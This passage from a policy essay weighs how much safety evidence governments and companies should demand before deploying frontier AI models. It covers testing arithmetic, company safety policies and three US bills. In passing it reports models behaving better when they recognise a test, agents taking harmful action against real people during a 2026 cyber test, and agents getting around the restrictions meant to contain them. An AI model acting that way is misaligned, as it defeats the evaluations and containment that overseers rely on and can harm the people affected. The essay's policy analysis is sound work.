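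A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that the best models of the time could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. An AI system that reads hospital scans cannot do this, so its test results at least describe the same behaviour that patients will get.

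Testing a capable agent can also be dangerous. In August 2026, AISI reported that its agents had taken sustained action against real people during a cybersecurity test. AISI had given the agents internet access because an attacker would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of the paused tests. Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. These precautions were sensible, but testing an agent offline reveals less about what it will do once a customer connects it to the internet.

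More capable systems also change when evidence is needed. A diagnostic program can't hurt patients until a clinic uses it, but a frontier model can do harm while its developer is still testing it or using it for research. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A rule that requires evidence only before public release would miss these risks.

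Sandboxes and staggered rollouts compensate for limited testing with close monitoring once people use a product. This monitoring is harder to rely on with advanced agents. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of a report based partly on 25 expert interviews, describes oversight as a combination of audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. If models become harder to monitor, evidence from both tests and actual use gets worse, and a regulator can't simply substitute one for the other.

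### When a failure could cost 10,000

In the earlier model of a deployment decision, a ministry was 60% sure that a tool worked, and a failure meant a loss of 20. A very capable agent may be less likely to fail but do far more harm if it does. Suppose a government is 99% sure that such a system is safe. The system brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 10,000 if it isn't, and a reliable test costs 1.

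Testing first is worth 8.9. Skipping the test saves 1 but adds an expected loss of 100, which is 1% of 10,000. The government should therefore skip it only if

0.99*R* + 1 > 0.01 × 10,000,

where *R* is the value of being early. That requires *R* to be more than 100, or ten times the benefit of the system itself. If being early had no value, the government would need to be more than 99.99% sure before skipping the test.

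These figures assume a reliable test, which AISI's results make doubtful. If the test never fails a safe system but misses half of the unsafe ones, testing and then deploying is worth −41.1, because half the expected loss remains. Deploying without a test is worth even less unless *R* is about 50 or more, and is better than not deploying only if *R* exceeds 91. If *R* is lower, the government should hold the system back until somebody has a better test. Testing and then deploying would be worthwhile only if the test caught more than about 91% of unsafe systems.

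An unreliable test was a reason to go ahead without it when a failure meant a loss of 20, but it is usually a reason to wait when the possible loss is 10,000. People who say that safety tests for frontier models are too immature to require may be right about the tests, but they still have to explain why an untested system should be deployed.

A developer can also reduce the possible loss. If it ran an agent on a sealed network, without access to money or other people's computers, and so kept the loss from any failure below 100, skipping the test would be the better choice even without a rival. But an agent this isolated is less useful, and the incidents of 2026 included agents getting around the restrictions meant to contain them.

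One objection is that anyone can justify a test by assuming a large enough disaster. If the possible loss were 1,000 instead of 10,000, the test would be worth skipping once *R* exceeded about 9. If the loss were 100,000, *R* would have to exceed about 1,000. Nobody knows which estimate of the loss is right. The objection is strong against vague fears that no test could confirm or dispel, but weaker where researchers can describe how a failure would happen and check for the abilities it requires, such as breaking into computer systems.

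### When losing to a rival would also be a disaster

Advocates of speed can argue that delay also risks an enormous loss. If an authoritarian government gained lasting control over other countries through AI, that might be as bad as the worst failure of an AI system. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

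This loss belongs in *R*, but as before, it counts against a test only to the extent that the test makes it more likely. Suppose the rival's dominance would also be a loss of 10,000. Then *R* reaches 100 only if the delay raises the chance of that dominance by one percentage point. When the two disasters are equally bad, the official is comparing the chance that the test prevents one with the chance that the delay causes the other.

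A one-point increase is conceivable. Suppose the United States leads by eight months, and losing the whole lead would raise the chance of Chinese dominance by 20 points, spread evenly over the period. Each lost day then raises that chance by about 0.08 points, so a test that takes more than 12 days off the lead raises it by more than one point and isn't worth running. The limit is little more than a day if dominance would be ten times as bad, and about four months if it would be a tenth as bad.

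So the argument from national dominance can outweigh a testing requirement for frontier models, though it could hardly do so for a reading tutor. An advocate still has to defend the 20 points and the even spread, and show how many days a given test would take off the lead. That number is usually smaller than the number of days the test takes, because development continues during testing.

### Company promises that depend on competitors

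AI companies have written the same reasoning into their safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing severe risks, to say that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

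The clause makes more sense for some dangers than for others. If a rival's model already helps anyone design a weapon, OpenAI prevents little by refusing the same help, because a criminal will use the other model. But if one company's agents act outside their instructions and break into computers, a second company's agents add to the damage by doing the same. A competitor's carelessness is therefore a poor reason to accept weaker evidence that a company's own agents stay under control.

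Anthropic's policy changed in a similar direction. Its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 the company removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. His argument has some merit, because a careful company that stops alone leaves development to less careful ones. But there will nearly always be a competitor who hasn't stopped, so a promise to pause only when others do may never take effect.

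Amodei's essay of September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a way out of this problem in three steps:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee.
2. Democratic governments and industry together control the pace of AI development.
3. The United States seeks safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls.

In November, Anthropic took the first step alone and delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. This was closer to the pause it no longer promised. According to the reasons quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and better alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei called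 six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, doubt that the delay is substantial. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports their estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which they think is slightly too low. They expect a short delay because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime. The group also estimated the effect of waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period, and Amodei wants a law that starts with 60 to 90 days.

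| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up as AI improves | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period for every improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges, from a group that wants AI development to slow down. Still, they show that two delays of similar length can set back progress by very different amounts. In the example with an eight-month lead, losing two or three days would raise the chance of the rival's dominance by about 0.2 points, well below the limit of one point. If Lifland's estimate is roughly right, a six-week pause to improve security does little to hold back dangerous AI, but it can produce a safer model while losing little progress. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would set back progress by about two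 months and raise the chance of the rival's dominance by some five points, so it would need to prevent much more harm to be justified.

Amodei and the forecasters draw different conclusions from the American lead. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers the worry about China by pointing out that the United States can slow it down in other ways, such as export controls, and has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. In this view, a country can use its lead to take time for safety, while race framing treats the same lead as a reason not to take that time.

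Lifland agrees that the time is worth spending but thinks there is far too little of it. The AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate that agreement. If China refused, the project would want the United States to develop AI as slowly as possible without losing, so even these critics of the race would let China's speed limit how cautious the United States could be.

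### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals on frontier models that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Part of the bar | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
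| Who must show it | Frontier developers, with more duties for the largest | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers |
| What kind of evidence | Published risk assessments and outside checks of the developer's safety plan | Outside verification | Tests of the model by government evaluators inside the company |
| How much | Enough to show that the plan adequately reduces catastrophic risk | Enough to win approval | Enough to meet government safety standards |
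| When | Reports before or at release | Before release | Before release or internal use |
| Who judges | Licensed private verifiers | The government, relying on private verifiers | The government |

Some details about FRONTIER come from a summary of the July version published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). That version had penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill, and it still contains no binding federal safety standards.

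FRONTIER mostly calls for evidence about a company, while SAFE calls for evidence about each model. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, says private verifiers would assess whether a developer's framework adequately reduces catastrophic risk when followed properly. King likes this approach because Congress would not have to write technical standards that soon go out of date. But a company can have a good plan and still build a dangerous model. Testing the model is more direct, although AISI's difficulties show that evaluators can't rely on tests alone. A good plan would also cover security and monitoring.

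SAFE is the only one of the three bills that would require testing before a company uses a model internally, and some of the incidents of 2026 began with internal use. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest bill but note that most of it would take 18 months to come into force. By then, developers will probably have replaced today's models several times. However, the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model.

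The sponsors released an outline of SAFE on 19 November. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Republican Celeste Maloy says that AI companies should be able "to show they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as drug regulation does. None of the three sponsors quoted there mentions China.

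Other politicians have used competition to support regulation. The Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the July version of FRONTIER with Trahan and presented it as a way to protect Americans and ensure that the country "remains the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomed FRONTIER as proof that "we can move fast and still get this right". In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) told Senate leaders that national security was at stake and asked for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. It wanted more examination of models before companies deploy them, including internally.

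The incidents have probably done more than either argument to prompt these proposals. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for new rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) cited researchers losing control of AI agents and regretted that Congress had left social media companies to regulate themselves. He introduced the MONITOR Act in December.

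Opponents can use the competitiveness argument most easily against MONITOR, because the bill would create the licence that David Sacks feared even a voluntary review would become. Yet Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. Although the administration still talks about winning, it now asks for more evidence than it did a year ago. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

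The companies' positions also need checking against their detailed proposals. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that it was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Six weeks later, Amodei proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and government power to block both releases and internal training. Whether Anthropic changed its mind or responded to criticism, lawmakers should judge it by the text it supports when a bill comes to a vote.

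### Habits that could carry over from other sectors

Officials who get used to weaker evidence for ordinary AI products might also accept it for frontier models. No study appears to have tested this, so what follows is inference from the cases in schools, defence and health care.

Waivers could most easily extend to more capable systems, because the Pentagon already uses frontier models. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive department policy for an agent that plans military operations as well as for an office chatbot, and his 30-day target applies to the latest models as they come out. President Trump's June memorandum does not specify how much testing must come before deployment. An official who has approved ten chatbot updates without trouble may approve an agent in the same way, although the agent can do far more damage.

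The habit of judging departments by how quickly they deploy AI could also spread. A government that ranks its departments this way gives managers a reason to connect agents to more systems and to remove the people who check them, because each check slows the work. A department could therefore rise in the ranking as its risk of a serious failure grows.

Testing a product by deploying it is the practice that should carry over least to more capable and autonomous AI. South Korea's schools could stop using AI textbooks, though at great cost, and Utah can let a company's waiver expire. Those schemes work because an institution can see the harm, the harm stays mostly with the people using the product, and someone can end the experiment. None of these conditions holds for an agent that copies data to outside computers. A staggered rollout also gives less protection. A faulty scan reader in the first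 group of hospitals doesn't endanger patients at the others, but an agent in the first group of companies can attack computers anywhere.

A less obvious precedent comes from medical devices, which regulators can clear because they are similar to older ones. A frontier developer might likewise argue that its new model is only slightly more capable than the last, which passed its tests. That could be true of every new model, yet the tenth could have very different abilities from the first. A regulator could keep these changes from going untested by requiring full tests whenever a model gains a listed ability, regardless of how its predecessor performed.

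So far, there is little sign that low standards are spreading to frontier models. In 2026 the government removed pre-market review for some medical software and ordered the military to field AI faster, but it also began asking frontier developers to accept more outside scrutiny. Officials apparently treat a model that can break into computers as a different kind of product from a program that suggests a diagnosis. That distinction will be harder to maintain as hospitals and schools buy agents built on the same frontier models.

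### How rivalry can raise the bar

Rivalry can also lead a country to demand more evidence, because an enemy can exploit a system that is unreliable or easy to break into. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example, since one of its two main purposes was to protect the weights of the next AI model. A rival that stole those weights would get in a day what the company had spent months building. In the model, theft would turn *R* into a loss. A country that expects its rival to steal an AI system therefore has good reason to test the system's security before training it, and not just before deploying it.

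The Cold War offers a stronger precedent. In 1968, after American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in Spain and Greenland, the Pentagon adopted the Walske criteria for nuclear weapons. The chance of an accidental nuclear explosion had to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime under normal conditions, and below one in a million in a crash or fire. The United States set these limits for the weapons on which its rivalry with the Soviet Union depended. Accidents prompted the change, not rivalry, but rivalry didn't prevent it.

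AI developers cannot show that their systems meet these limits or Starr's target for nuclear plants. A country also finds it easier to be patient with a weapon it hopes never to use than with a product that earns money every day.

Rivalry between countries leads governments to demand more evidence mainly about faults that an opponent could exploit. It gives defence officials a reason to check whether a model leaks secrets, follows instructions hidden in a document or misreads a decoy, but no particular reason to check whether a chatbot weakens children's arithmetic. China's reviews of chatbots, which focus on political content, show how selective a government under competitive pressure can be.

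An AI failure that no country can contain would hurt rival countries too. In September 2026, the White House agreed with China to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei welcomed in a footnote. A hotline only helps after something has gone wrong. The two governments could do more by sharing their testing records, as in the stag hunt. But they would have to leave out the results that reveal what their best systems can do, and those may be the results the other side most needs as proof that the tests took place.
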